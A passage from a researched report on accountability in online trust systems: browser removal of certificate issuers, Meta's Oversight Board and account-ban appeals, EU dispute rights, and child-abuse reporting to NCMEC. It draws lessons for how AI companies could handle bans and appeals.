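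Netlock, a Hungarian issuer, had a smaller version of Chunghwa's problem. In April 2024 it found 522 certificates containing text that the rules no longer allowed. It revoked most of them within a week but let some customers, including banks, government offices and the postal service, wait until 30 April because they were "of major importance for the national economy". A commenter in the incident thread (nagy.nikolett, *NETLOCK*, 2024) replied that a customer's size and sector were irrelevant and asked for evidence of the specific harm that prompt revocation would have caused. Netlock had not assessed this, and it eventually conceded the point.

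Google announced on 30 May 2025 that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from both companies. Google's notice, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), requires an issuer to provide value to Chrome's users "that exceeds the risk" of keeping it on the list. It cites a pattern of compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress.

A single late revocation would not have been enough for removal. Chrome's staff had said so in the incident thread *DigiCert*, about a large American issuer that also revoked certificates late but stayed on the list. They said they always weigh the wider context. This is sensible, but it makes the standard hard to predict, especially as Google publishes no measure of an issuer's value or risk. A small national issuer seems to be at a disadvantage, because few Chrome users visit the sites it serves, while its mistakes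 could endanger all of them. Large issuers can lose trust too. *Google cuts trust in Chunghwa Telecom's certificates* (Jing and Li, 2025) recounts how Symantec, once a major issuer, lost Chrome's trust over widespread faulty certificates and sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

Chunghwa replied that the removal was unrelated to security flaws or leaked keys. According to Focus Taiwan, the company said it had been slow to adjust some procedures to Chrome's new policy and now complied fully. But it had broken the rules again that spring, when it moved government certificates to a newer system without checking whether each domain's owner allowed Chunghwa to issue them. In another thread, tmkuo's *Chunghwa Telecom* (2025), the company agreed that it had also revoked those certificates late.

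### Sparing the websites

Chrome continued to trust any certificate from the two issuers that a public log had recorded by the end of 31 July 2025, and rejected those recorded later. Site owners could keep their certificates until they expired, then buy from another issuer. If Google had removed the two issuers outright, thousands of Taiwanese and Hungarian sites would have shown a full-page warning overnight. The log's timestamp is a better test than the date in the certificate, which the issuer writes. According to the 2019 ballot, issuers had backdated certificates to get round earlier deadlines.

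The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, investigated what this meant for public services. Its 2026 investigation report, *調查報告*, counts 11,409 valid certificates from the government service in May 2025. It states that all of them would have failed on 1 August if nobody had acted, but Google's notice shows that Chrome would have kept accepting them until they expired.

Taiwan had some warning in January 2025, when Google told Chunghwa that it would not approve the government service's certificates because it saw no real commitment to improve. The ministry then paid NT$83 million (about US$2.5 million) for two years of certificates from a second supplier, TWCA, and told agencies in March to install them alongside Chunghwa's. The ministry says it had planned this spending anyway. A web server could use only one of the two certificates at a time, and an administrator at each agency had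 to switch between them by hand.

The Control Yuan found no actual damage to public services, and it put part of the blame on the ministry. Officials already knew in June 2024, according to meeting minutes, that the late revocations might affect Google's decision, but they did not make Chunghwa prepare for mass revocations. The ministry later fined Chunghwa NT$500,000 for another batch of faulty certificates. By early 2026 the government service was planning to close.

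Google had treated Entrust similarly a year earlier. Entrust admitted in 2024 to issuing more than 26,000 faulty certificates, and that June Google announced that Chrome would not trust Entrust certificates issued after 31 October, according to Entrust's competitor DigiCert (2024). Mozilla also removed Entrust, and published a detailed explanation. The security executive Trey Ford, quoted by Information Security Buzz, contrasted that explanation with Google's notice on Chunghwa and Netlock. The Control Yuan also complained that Google's notice lacked detail. The notice did not name any rule that Chunghwa had broken, so investigators had to ask the ministry and the company for a list.

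### How outsiders can check the decisions

The list had eight entries, each with the number of a public incident thread. Very few private sanctions come with this much public evidence. Anyone who doubts Google's judgement of Chunghwa can read the threads and decide whether they amount to a pattern.

Part of the evidence comes from certificate transparency logs, which Google engineers designed after the DigiNotar breach. Anyone can search these logs, and their operators can add entries but can't change existing ones without detection. When an issuer submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, and Chrome and Safari reject new certificates that lack such timestamps. If an intruder made a false Google certificate today, those browsers would reject it unless the intruder logged it, where Google could see it. The logs don't stop an issuer from making a bad certificate, and they help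 only if somebody checks them.

Many people check what issuers report. In June 2024 Netlock failed to register four intermediate certificates, which an issuer uses to sign its customers' certificates, in the root programs' shared database. It later said in a thread, nagy.nikolett's *NETLOCK*, that it had registered them. Rob Stradling of Sectigo checked with a free log search and found that Netlock had registered four different ones. Netlock took another eight days to correct this. Chrome's staff warned in the same thread, almost a year before they acted, that Netlock's handling of incidents was falling into "a concerning pattern".

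Anyone may open an incident thread, according to Mozilla's *CA/Incident Dashboard*. The issuer must then explain what went wrong and when, list the affected certificates, and answer questions within a week. Mozilla counted about 160 incidents in twelve months, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *2025-06-10 Minutes of the Forum Toronto F2F* (2025), so browser makers do not remove an issuer for every mistake.

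The system still depends heavily on volunteers and employees of competing issuers. In June 2026, a year after losing Chrome's trust, Netlock still had to answer to the other browsers and missed another deadline. It found a technical fault and repaired it within hours, but reported it publicly only on 3 July, about two weeks late and after an outsider had opened a thread. Levente's *NETLOCK* (2026), the company's own account, attributes the delay to a process that began counting time only once someone had logged the problem as an incident.

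Browser makers can also increase the pressure in stages. They ask questions in the thread, demand a separate report for each missed deadline, and may refuse to approve an issuer's newer certificates, as Google did with the Taiwanese service. Distrust of new certificates comes later, and even then the issuer can still face penalties. The Chrome Root Program's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) warned both companies that further violations could bring earlier removal or limits on the domains they could serve.

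*Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a post on the practitioner blog Unmitigated Risk, defends the removals as accountability in practice. It argues that issuers accepted the rules when they joined and cannot start disputing them during an incident. The public record supports this defence, at least as it applies to the issuers.

### Judges without an appeal court

The browser makers' own accountability is less clear. Apple, Chrome and Mozilla largely drive the system, according to *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* in the specialist newsletter Feisty Duck. Google wrote the standard that Chunghwa failed, collected some of the evidence with its own monitoring tools and made the decision. It also issues certificates, so it judges its competitors. Chunghwa could promise to improve and apply again, and it hoped to regain Chrome's trust by March 2026, but it could not appeal to an independent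 body. Taiwan's government was in an even weaker position, because it depended on the certificates and had no formal part in the process.

Defenders reply that no browser maker decides for the others, and this case supports them. Microsoft's Edge and Apple's Safari still trusted Chunghwa after Google's announcement. Mozilla had planned to withdraw website trust from an old Chunghwa root certificate in April 2025, but because of the age of its key. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* scheduled the removal of that trust from any root key made before 2006, regardless of its owner's conduct.

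The Taiwanese ministry asked Mozilla for more time. Mozilla discussed the request in a public forum, under the title *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA*, and listed the options it was considering. It kept trusting certificates issued up to 15 April 2025 and rejected only later ones (Jing and Chan, 2025, *Firefox agrees trust transition for Chunghwa Telecom eCAs*). Mozilla was reconsidering its own plan, so this was not an appeal, but the people affected were heard and got a better result.

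A website needs a certificate that works in every major browser. Jing and Li cite figures that put Chrome's market share at more than 66% worldwide and nearly 60% in Taiwan. A shop in Taipei gains little from a certificate that Safari accepts if most of its customers use Chrome and see a warning. When other browser makers disagree with Google, outsiders have a reason to re-examine the decision, but the issuer still loses most of its business.

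Governments can limit browser makers' power to some extent. European Union law now requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from issuers that national authorities supervise, and Microsoft told the Forum in June 2025 that it was adapting Edge to comply. Many security researchers opposed the law because a browser maker that must accept an issuer may be unable to drop it quickly after a failure like DigiNotar's.

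### What AI companies could copy

AI developers could copy much of this without revealing anyone's conversations. If a faulty detector led a developer to ban a thousand innocent accounts, the developer could publish an incident thread about its own mistake without naming the banned users. The thread could explain when the fault began, how it came to light and what the developer has changed, and the developer could answer outsiders' questions there.

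AI developers could also use staged sanctions and cut-off dates, mainly against the resellers and cloud hosts that supply their models to others. A reseller that ignores abuse is roughly like a careless certificate issuer, because many honest customers depend on it. The developer could first bar it from taking on new customers and give the existing ones a few months to move. A cut-off date would make no sense for the fake investment adviser, who would use the extra months to defraud more people.

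AI companies would find the logs much harder to copy. A website hands its certificate to every visitor, so publishing it in a log reveals very little. A chatbot user's prompts are private, and a public list of banned accounts would shame people who were wrongly banned along with those who broke the rules. Outsiders also couldn't use such a list to check whether the bans were correct. Software can detect a wrong country code in a certificate, and everyone who runs it gets the same answer, but somebody has to read the conversation and use judgement to tell the scammer from the bank trainer.

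AI companies would therefore have to rely more on auditors who see the evidence in confidence. Taiwan's ministry paid for such audits of its certificate service every year. The October 2023 report contained no warning, although the faulty certificates had only begun to appear the month before. In October 2024 the auditors described the missed deadlines, months after outsiders had argued about them in public.

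## Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump and the appeals that followed

Social networks have to judge what people write, and software cannot settle that the way it can check whether a certificate has the wrong country code. They call the work of writing a platform's conduct rules and applying them to users "trust and safety". In 2020 Facebook, which renamed itself Meta the following year, began to let an outside body, the Oversight Board, review some of its decisions. The Board had been taking cases for only a few months when Facebook sent it the suspension of Donald Trump.

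### The suspension and the ruling

On 6 January 2021 a mob broke into the US Capitol while Congress was counting the votes that would make Joe Biden president. At 16:21 Trump posted a video that told the rioters to go home but repeated his false claim of a stolen election and added, "We love you. You're very special." Facebook removed it 80 minutes later. At 18:07 he posted a written statement about "great patriots", which Facebook removed within eight minutes, and it blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block "indefinitely", and on 21 January, the day after he left office, it asked the Oversight Board whether the indefinite block had been right.

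The Oversight Board agreed in its May 2021 ruling, *Former President Trump's suspension*, that both posts broke a published rule against praising people engaged in violence. Trump's representatives argued that he had called for peace. The Board found that call perfunctory and gave more weight to the violence still under way when he posted and to his 35 million Facebook followers.

But the Oversight Board rejected the indefinite suspension. Facebook normally deleted a post, suspended an account for a fixed time or closed it permanently. No published rule mentioned indefinite suspension, and Facebook had no criteria for ending one. The Board gave the company six months to choose and justify a penalty that fitted its rules. It refused to choose one itself, and accused Facebook of avoiding its responsibilities by imposing a vague penalty and then referring the case to the Board.

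The Board objected more to the vagueness of the penalty than to its severity. A user under an indefinite suspension cannot tell what would end it, and the company can keep or lift it for unstated reasons, including political ones. A minority of members thought the events of 6 January alone could justify a permanent ban, which Facebook's rules did allow.

The Board also had trouble getting evidence. It asked Facebook 46 questions, of which Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Unlike a court, the Board could not order it to answer. Facebook would not say whether politicians or their staff had contacted it about the suspension, or how far its own design choices had amplified Trump's posts. Without knowing about the amplification, the Board found it hard to judge whether milder steps, taken earlier, would have been enough.

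### The two-year term and the reinstatement

In June 2021, Facebook announced that Trump's suspension would last two years from 7 January (Clegg, 2021, *In Response to Oversight Board, Trump Suspended for Two Years*). This was the highest penalty under new rules for public figures, which the company published on the day of the announcement.

Trump now had a fixed term under a published rule, but Facebook had written the rule five months after his posts, which looks like retroactive punishment. But its existing rules had already forbidden the posts and allowed it to close an account permanently, so two years was less than the maximum penalty he could have expected. Facebook also agreed to carry out 15 of the Board's 19 recommendations in full, and it published how it counts violations, or "strikes", towards a penalty.

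Meta restored Trump's accounts in January 2023 with what it called "new guardrails" against repeat offences (Ortutay and Colvin, 2023, *Donald Trump is reinstated to Facebook after 2-year ban*). A new violation could lead to another suspension of one month to two years. Just Security's *Is Meta Up for the Challenge Now That It's Reinstated Trump* objected that Meta still had as much discretion as ever, because it could now limit the reach of some posts that broke no rules.

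Meta dropped these extra penalties in July 2024, during the presidential campaign. The company said Americans should be able to hear from the nominees on the same basis (Malay Mail, 2024). The principle is respectable, but Trump had already declared his candidacy when Meta imposed the penalties.

### The $25 million settlement

Trump had sued Facebook in 2021, alleging that the suspension violated the First Amendment. The claim was weak because Facebook is a private company, and a federal judge dismissed his similar suit against Twitter in 2022. Yet in January 2025, nine days after Trump returned to office, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle the suit. About $22 million would go to his presidential library, according to OPB's *Meta agrees to pay Trump $25 million to settle lawsuit* (2025). Meta did not admit wrongdoing, and Trump signed the agreement in the Oval Office, according to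 the Benton Institute's *Meta to Pay $25 Million to Settle 2021 Trump Lawsuit*.

Trump had raised the lawsuit over dinner with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the previous November, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Meta will pay $25 million to settle Trump lawsuit* (Miller and Madhani, 2025). Meta also gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural committee and announced that it would drop fact-checking, as Trump and his allies had long wanted. Google later paid $24.5 million to settle Trump's parallel suit. Bloomberg Government's *Google to Pay $24.5 Million to End Trump Jan. 6 Ban Lawsuit* noted that, at the time, Google could have lost its advertising exchange in the Justice Department's antitrust case.

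The settlement does not show that the suspension was wrong. The Board had upheld it, and no court had ruled for Trump. Companies often settle weak claims to end them, and the sum was trivial for Meta. But Meta fought the claim for more than three years, then agreed to pay once Trump was running the government that regulates it, and the strength of the claim does not explain that change. Fear of the new administration seems the most likely explanation, though there is no public proof of a bargain.

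The Board had told Facebook to shield the staff who judge influential users from political interference. That would not have helped in Trump's case, because the pressure fell on the chief executive. The Board can review a suspension, but it has no say over whether Meta later pays the suspended user. Anyone at Meta who now considers sanctioning a powerful politician knows that the company may face consequences for it years later, when that politician is in office. An ordinary user has no such leverage, even with a much better case than Trump's.

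### The Oversight Board's money and powers

Meta is the Oversight Board's only funder. It pays into a trust and cannot take the money back, so it can't punish a ruling that way. The company announced $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million later, according to the Board. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, Reuters reported.

Meta can, however, decline to give the Board more money. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly and might end it after 2028. A month later the Board obtained another $13 million, enough to operate through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, said that Meta had also promised to keep referring difficult cases. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We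 Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, one of the Board's founding members maintains that Meta's money has not compromised the Board's independence, but would prefer a fund that the whole industry pays into.

Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual cases, such as a ruling that a post should be restored, but it only has to respond to the Board's policy recommendations. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), Meta had implemented or made progress on 74% of more than 300 recommendations. The Board asks for proof of implementation, but "progress" is a broad term. In the Trump case, for example, the Board asked Meta to publish the number of accounts it restricts, by region and country. Meta has since marked what appears to be that recommendation as complete, saying that its reports to regulators contain enough detail.

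The Board can hear only a tiny share of disputes. Its 21 members choose a few of the cases that users and Meta send them, and write long, reasoned decisions on the most important. Users can appeal decisions about posts, but the Board's charter does not let them appeal the closing of an account. The Board heard Trump's case only because Facebook referred it.

The Oversight Board did not review a permanent ban until June 2026, in a case that Meta had also referred to it. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board upheld the ban but criticised how Meta had reached it. Meta had reviewed the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. It had restricted the account ten times before, each time only by blocking live broadcasts, and Instagram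 had no penalty between that restriction and permanent closure. Meta's published rules also conflicted, with one page imposing a 30-day restriction after five strikes and another after ten.

### Rights to notice and appeal

Civil society groups and academics had set out a more ordinary kind of protection in 2018, in the Santa Clara Principles. The principles ask companies for three things:

- numbers: publish how many posts they remove and how many accounts they suspend;
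- notice: tell each affected user which rule he broke and how the company detected it;
- appeal: offer a timely review by a person who did not make the first decision.

Companies that endorse the principles face no consequences for ignoring them. The European Union's Digital Services Act turned much the same ideas into law. Under Article 17, a company that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons that covers the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. Under Article 20, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must engage with that body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision.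 Users can still go to court.

These rules give ordinary European users the right to challenge the loss of an account before an outside body, a right the Oversight Board does not give them. In practice, the right has been much less useful for accounts than for posts.

### What the overturn rates measure

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) has the best recent figures. The Centre is certified to handle disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them within its remit, and made about 10,300 decisions. It asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the platform followed its own rules. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could do this.

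| Type of dispute | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Post left up after a complaint | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Post removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

People mostly bring disputes they think they can win, so the 59% is not the platforms' overall error rate. It is also weak evidence about wrongful bans, because nearly half of the reviewed cases concerned posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. Three campaign groups, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the disputes about posts left up. Campaigners choose clear examples, so one would expect a high overturn rate.

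In the other 72% of decisions, the platform did not supply the content within 30 days, so the Centre found for the user by default. Counting these, users won about 88% of the time, but a default does not show who was right. An earlier count in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), covering about 1,500 decisions made by August 2025, found that more than three-quarters went against platforms.

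Most of the defaults involved account suspensions. People sent the Centre more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. The Centre asks only for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find it, or send the user's profile description instead. The 35% rate may be too high or too low, because nobody outside Meta knows how the cases with content differ from the thousands without it.

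A user who wins may still get nothing. TikTok told the Centre that it had restored the post of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended for hate speech. But platforms don't consistently report whether they have complied, and the Centre knows of only a handful of decisions that platforms carried out, among more than 1,000 in the three groups' cases. The average decision takes 65 days, which is a long time for someone who sells through the account.

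### Automated bans, automated appeals

Many users complained in 2025 and 2026 that Meta had closed their accounts by mistake and that software had rejected their appeals. More than 750 people sent the Oversight Board usable comments on its June 2026 case, largely describing such experiences. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Others had paid for Meta's premium support and still got no useful help.

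Some of the people who made these complaints may have broken the rules. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes some better-documented cases, drawing on New York Times reporting. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees, but got her accounts back only after the newspaper intervened. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers until Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March 2026, citing fraud. A week later, Meta rejected her appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

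The Hansons live in Portugal, where that sentence appears to be wrong. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users about out-of-court settlement when they lose an internal complaint. Appeals Centre Europe had been accepting disputes about fraud since December, but a user who believed Meta's message would not have known that this option existed.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would give AI a larger role in judging accounts and handling appeals, and later laid off staff who did that work. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for human review. A Meta spokesman told the Times that the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He said Meta's older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about.

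Meta may be right about using software for the first decision, since software reads far more posts than people can and tired reviewers make mistakes too. But an appeal is useful only if the second reviewer catches what the first one missed, and two similar programs are likely to miss the same things. If the first program mistakes a hacked account for an abuser's, the second will probably make the same mistake from the same evidence. A lower average error rate does not fix that. Meta has not given outsiders the data needed to check its figures.

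Meta's cross-check programme gives some prominent accounts some protection from such mistakes by having staff take a second look before the company acts against them. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) asked why this had not protected the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against Trump, which Meta had removed shortly before the US midterm elections. The Board also criticised Meta for wrongly applying its fraud rules to the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his election campaign. Meta blamed technical faults, while critics alleged suppression, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). Ordinary error is plausible, given how many other accounts Meta has closed by mistake. But Meta has paid Trump $25 million, so it can't expect his opponents to accept that explanation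 without evidence.

### What would carry over to chatbots

AI companies could adopt the Santa Clara Principles now, and some already offer appeals. The Oversight Board's objection to indefinite suspension also applies to AI companies, since the chatbot terms that Pandit and colleagues examined are similarly vague about penalties. An outside board could criticise those terms without reading anyone's conversations.

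European law covers chatbots only in part. The duty to give reasons applies to hosting services, which store information at their users' request, and this arguably includes chatbots that save conversations. The rights to an internal complaint and out-of-court settlement apply only to online platforms, which also spread that information to the public. A private chat with a bot doesn't qualify, but a site where users publish characters or images they made with AI probably would. ChatGPT has been designated a very large search engine, but neither right applies to search engines.

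If legislators extended both rights to chatbots and a developer banned the bank trainer who had written prompts like a scammer's, he could let the outside body read his conversations. A reviewer might quickly see that he was teaching bank staff, but the developer may also have relied on his payment details, a tip from another company or a resemblance to other banned accounts. The reviewer would need to see that evidence in confidence, since publishing it would help real scammers. Meta's record suggests that many developers would not send it. Legislators could make a default decision binding, so that a developer that didn't respond had to reopen the account, but then scammers would file appeals in bulk and hope for a missed deadline.

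The founding Oversight Board member who wrote in Just Security wants AI companies to set up independent boards that choose their own members, have binding powers and can act before harm occurs. Such boards would improve on the present arrangement, in which the company hears every appeal. But they would still depend on the company for evidence, as the Oversight Board did when Facebook refused to answer its questions about Trump.

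An outside body would have even more trouble finding abuse that an AI company fails to stop. Anyone could read Trump's posts and argue that Facebook had acted too late or too harshly. The Slovak campaigners could find hateful posts, report them and challenge the platform when it left them up. Nobody can do this with a stranger's chatbot conversation. The fake investment adviser's victims see only the messages he sends them, and may not know which company's model wrote them. If the developer misses him, outsiders don't have the conversation they would need to prove it.

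## Child-abuse reports and shared hash databases

American law requires a provider that becomes aware of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. Since 2024, the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and attempts to entice children online. Companies still largely decide for themselves whether to tell the police about a user's violent threats.

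NCMEC adds what information it can to each report and makes the report available to the police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year, about 99% of them from companies. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total.

A large company that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $1 million for a repeat offence. But the law does not require any company to search for the material, and those that do search decide how.

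### From a hash match to an investigator

A chatbot developer can detect known child-abuse images that users upload. Its software computes a hash of each uploaded image, a short code derived from the file, and compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. NCMEC shares more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that have asked for them. NCMEC's analysts review each image at least three times before adding its hash to the list.

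If the hashes match, an employee of the developer may look at the file to confirm the match. The developer then normally closes the account and files a report. A useful report includes the file, the user's name and email address, and the IP address, which identifies the user's internet connection. The law leaves nearly all of these details to the developer's discretion.

NCMEC's software recognises files that its analysts have already labelled, so the analysts can concentrate on new ones. NCMEC works out where the user probably is and refers the report to police there, which in the United States usually means an Internet Crimes Against Children task force. An investigator can then find out from the internet provider whose connection was used, and ask a judge for a warrant to search the home.

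This process fails if the company leaves out the details. More than 10% of the industry's reports in 2025 contained too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offence took place.

### Why companies search voluntarily

Congress has a constitutional reason to keep companies' searches voluntary. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and courts can exclude evidence from unlawful ones. It does not restrict a company that examines its customers' files on its own initiative, and the police may repeat the company's search without a warrant as long as they go no further. If Congress ordered companies to scan everything, defendants could argue that the companies had become government agents and that every scan was a warrantless search. A duty to search might therefore help offenders avoid conviction.

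In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a governmental body, or at least acted as the government's agent, and that it had conducted a new search by opening an email AOL had sent it. AOL's software had matched one of the email's four attached images, but an NCMEC analyst opened the email and looked at all four. Ackerman's conviction survived because the courts later found that the investigators had acted in good faith. NCMEC still calls itself a private organisation in its Senate testimony (Shehan, 2026, *Testimony of Staca Shehan*).

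In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to images that its staff had seen before, and Google reported them automatically, without anyone at the company checking the report. A police investigator then opened the files without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit ruled this unlawful because he had learned more from the files than Google had from the match, and it overturned the conviction. Other federal appeals courts have accepted similar searches, so the law differs between regions.

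*Wilson* gives companies a good reason to have someone look at a file before reporting it, because police in the western states can then usually open the same file without a warrant. But companies can send far more reports if they automate them, and Amazon sent more than a million automated reports in 2025.

### Amazon's million reports

In July 2025 the New York Times reported that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were "flooding the internet". NCMEC had counted 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. In September NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) gave a lower total for the same months, 440,419, but did not describe what the reports contained. A press release for a Senate bill cited the Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

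A Bloomberg investigation found in January 2026 that Amazon had scanned images gathered from the public web before using them to train AI models (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, The Star, 2026). Amazon had removed and reported anything that seemed to match a known abuse image. It said none of the material it reported was AI-generated.

The misunderstanding arose partly from NCMEC's form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". A company might tick it because a user had made an abuse image with its model, a user had asked for one and been refused, or the company had found an old abuse photograph in its training data. On the day Bloomberg published, the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn calculated in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the half-year's AI-related reports had involved no AI-generated images. She asked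 NCMEC to change the form and correct the public record. NCMEC replied that it was modernising its systems, but that companies still decided how much to tell it.

The Times had run a correction the day after its original story. As Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out, the Times said only that the total included attempts to create images as well as finished ones, which was also wrong for most of the reports.

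In her letter, even Pfefferkorn overestimated how much abuse material Amazon had found, because she first assumed the matches were genuine. In April, Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 reports from the scans. Only 4,376 concerned abuse material, and Amazon retracted the other 99.6% as false positives.

A tool that compares files with a list of known abuse images can produce many false matches if it looks for resemblance rather than exact copies. An exact hash changes completely when someone crops or resizes an image, so companies also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when images look similar. Companies choose how similar two hashes must be to count as a match, and Amazon deliberately set a loose threshold. It scanned billions of files. If the total was two billion, its tool wrongly flagged only about one in 1,800, but almost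 every match was still wrong because abuse images were so rare in the data.

Amazon's mistakes did not put individual users under suspicion, because the images came from the public web and the reports named nobody. If a company used the same threshold on its customers' private photographs, it could report huge numbers of innocent people. Amazon takes more care with its photo storage service, where people check the matches. That service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025.

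### Amazon's defence

Amazon argued that it had been cautious because it would rather discard a million harmless images than train a model on one image of child abuse. It kept the suspect files out of its models. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company also says it warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be actionable, and that it used a separate channel so they would not dilute its other reports.

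Caution is a good reason to remove a doubtful image from training data, but not to report it to NCMEC without checking. Amazon loses almost nothing by removing a harmless image, whereas NCMEC and the police have to deal with every report. According to NCMEC, the reports did not include the suspect file or its hash. NCMEC also told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only a week before Bloomberg's article.

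Amazon said in January that it did not have the information needed for an actionable report, but this was only partly true. By April it had found the available web addresses for confirmed images and given them to NCMEC, which can ask the hosts to take such images down. Amazon could presumably have done some of this in 2025, when the pages were more likely to still be online.

The law gave Amazon little reason to try harder. A company risks a fine if it knowingly fails to report, but not if it reports too much or leaves out the details. NCMEC could complain, but it had no power to make Amazon improve its reports. It also depends partly on Amazon, which helps fund it and has a seat on its board. NCMEC criticised Amazon publicly once Bloomberg asked, but by then the public had misunderstood the figures for six months.

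Pressure from Congress seems to have worked better. In April 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, published NCMEC's complaints about Amazon and seven other companies and demanded answers. The committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* shows how little NCMEC had achieved alone. TikTok had told NCMEC that other work took priority and that it could not say when it would stop reporting irrelevant content. More than 90% of the reports from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were useless at first. xAI resubmitted them with users' details only after NCMEC took the matter to X Corp., which runs the social network X.

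By August all eight companies had taken substantive steps, according to an NCMEC letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon now has people check each match from the public web before reporting it, and includes the file and its web address in the report. The committee was praising its chairman, but NCMEC had no obvious reason to flatter companies it had criticised in March.

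### The other AI-related reports

NCMEC received 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025. About 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing investigators could use. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the remaining reports.

| What the report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| Use of AI tools to alter or engage with an abuse file, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
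| AI involved, but unclear how | More than 133,000 |
| Attempts to generate abuse material from an uploaded image and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse material found in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming through chat | More than 3,000 |

These categories add up to about 330,000, which leaves some 70,000 reports unexplained. Those reports may also belong in the unclear group, because EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) puts that group at more than 200,000.

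NCMEC's annual report combines three of the categories into 182,000 cases of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-made abuse material. Most of these come from the 145,000 reports about altering or engaging with a file, a vague category that may include people who uploaded an existing abuse image to a chatbot and got nothing back. Such an upload is still a serious offence, but it does not add a new image to those in circulation.

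The checkbox inflated the figures by a million reports, but companies also failed to flag most of the AI-generated files they sent. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* states that its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while companies had marked only about 11,000. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom offenders have victimised with such images.

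People who look at the images provide better evidence of growth. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse material and has it taken down, reported more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It says they remain a comparatively small share of what its analysts deal with (IWF, 2026).

News headlines have been slower to change. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* compared 4,700 reports in 2023 with just over 400,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure excludes Amazon's reports but includes all those in which the role of AI is unclear. Childlight, the research institute that calculated the increase, had warned that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge in AI-generated material.

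### What a report count measures

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC rose about 79-fold, from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, while the number of pieces of content they covered rose only 23-fold. Part of the increase comes from how the company divides its findings into reports. According to WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), the 947 reports covered 3,252 pieces of content, or more than three each, whereas a year later OpenAI filed roughly one report per piece.

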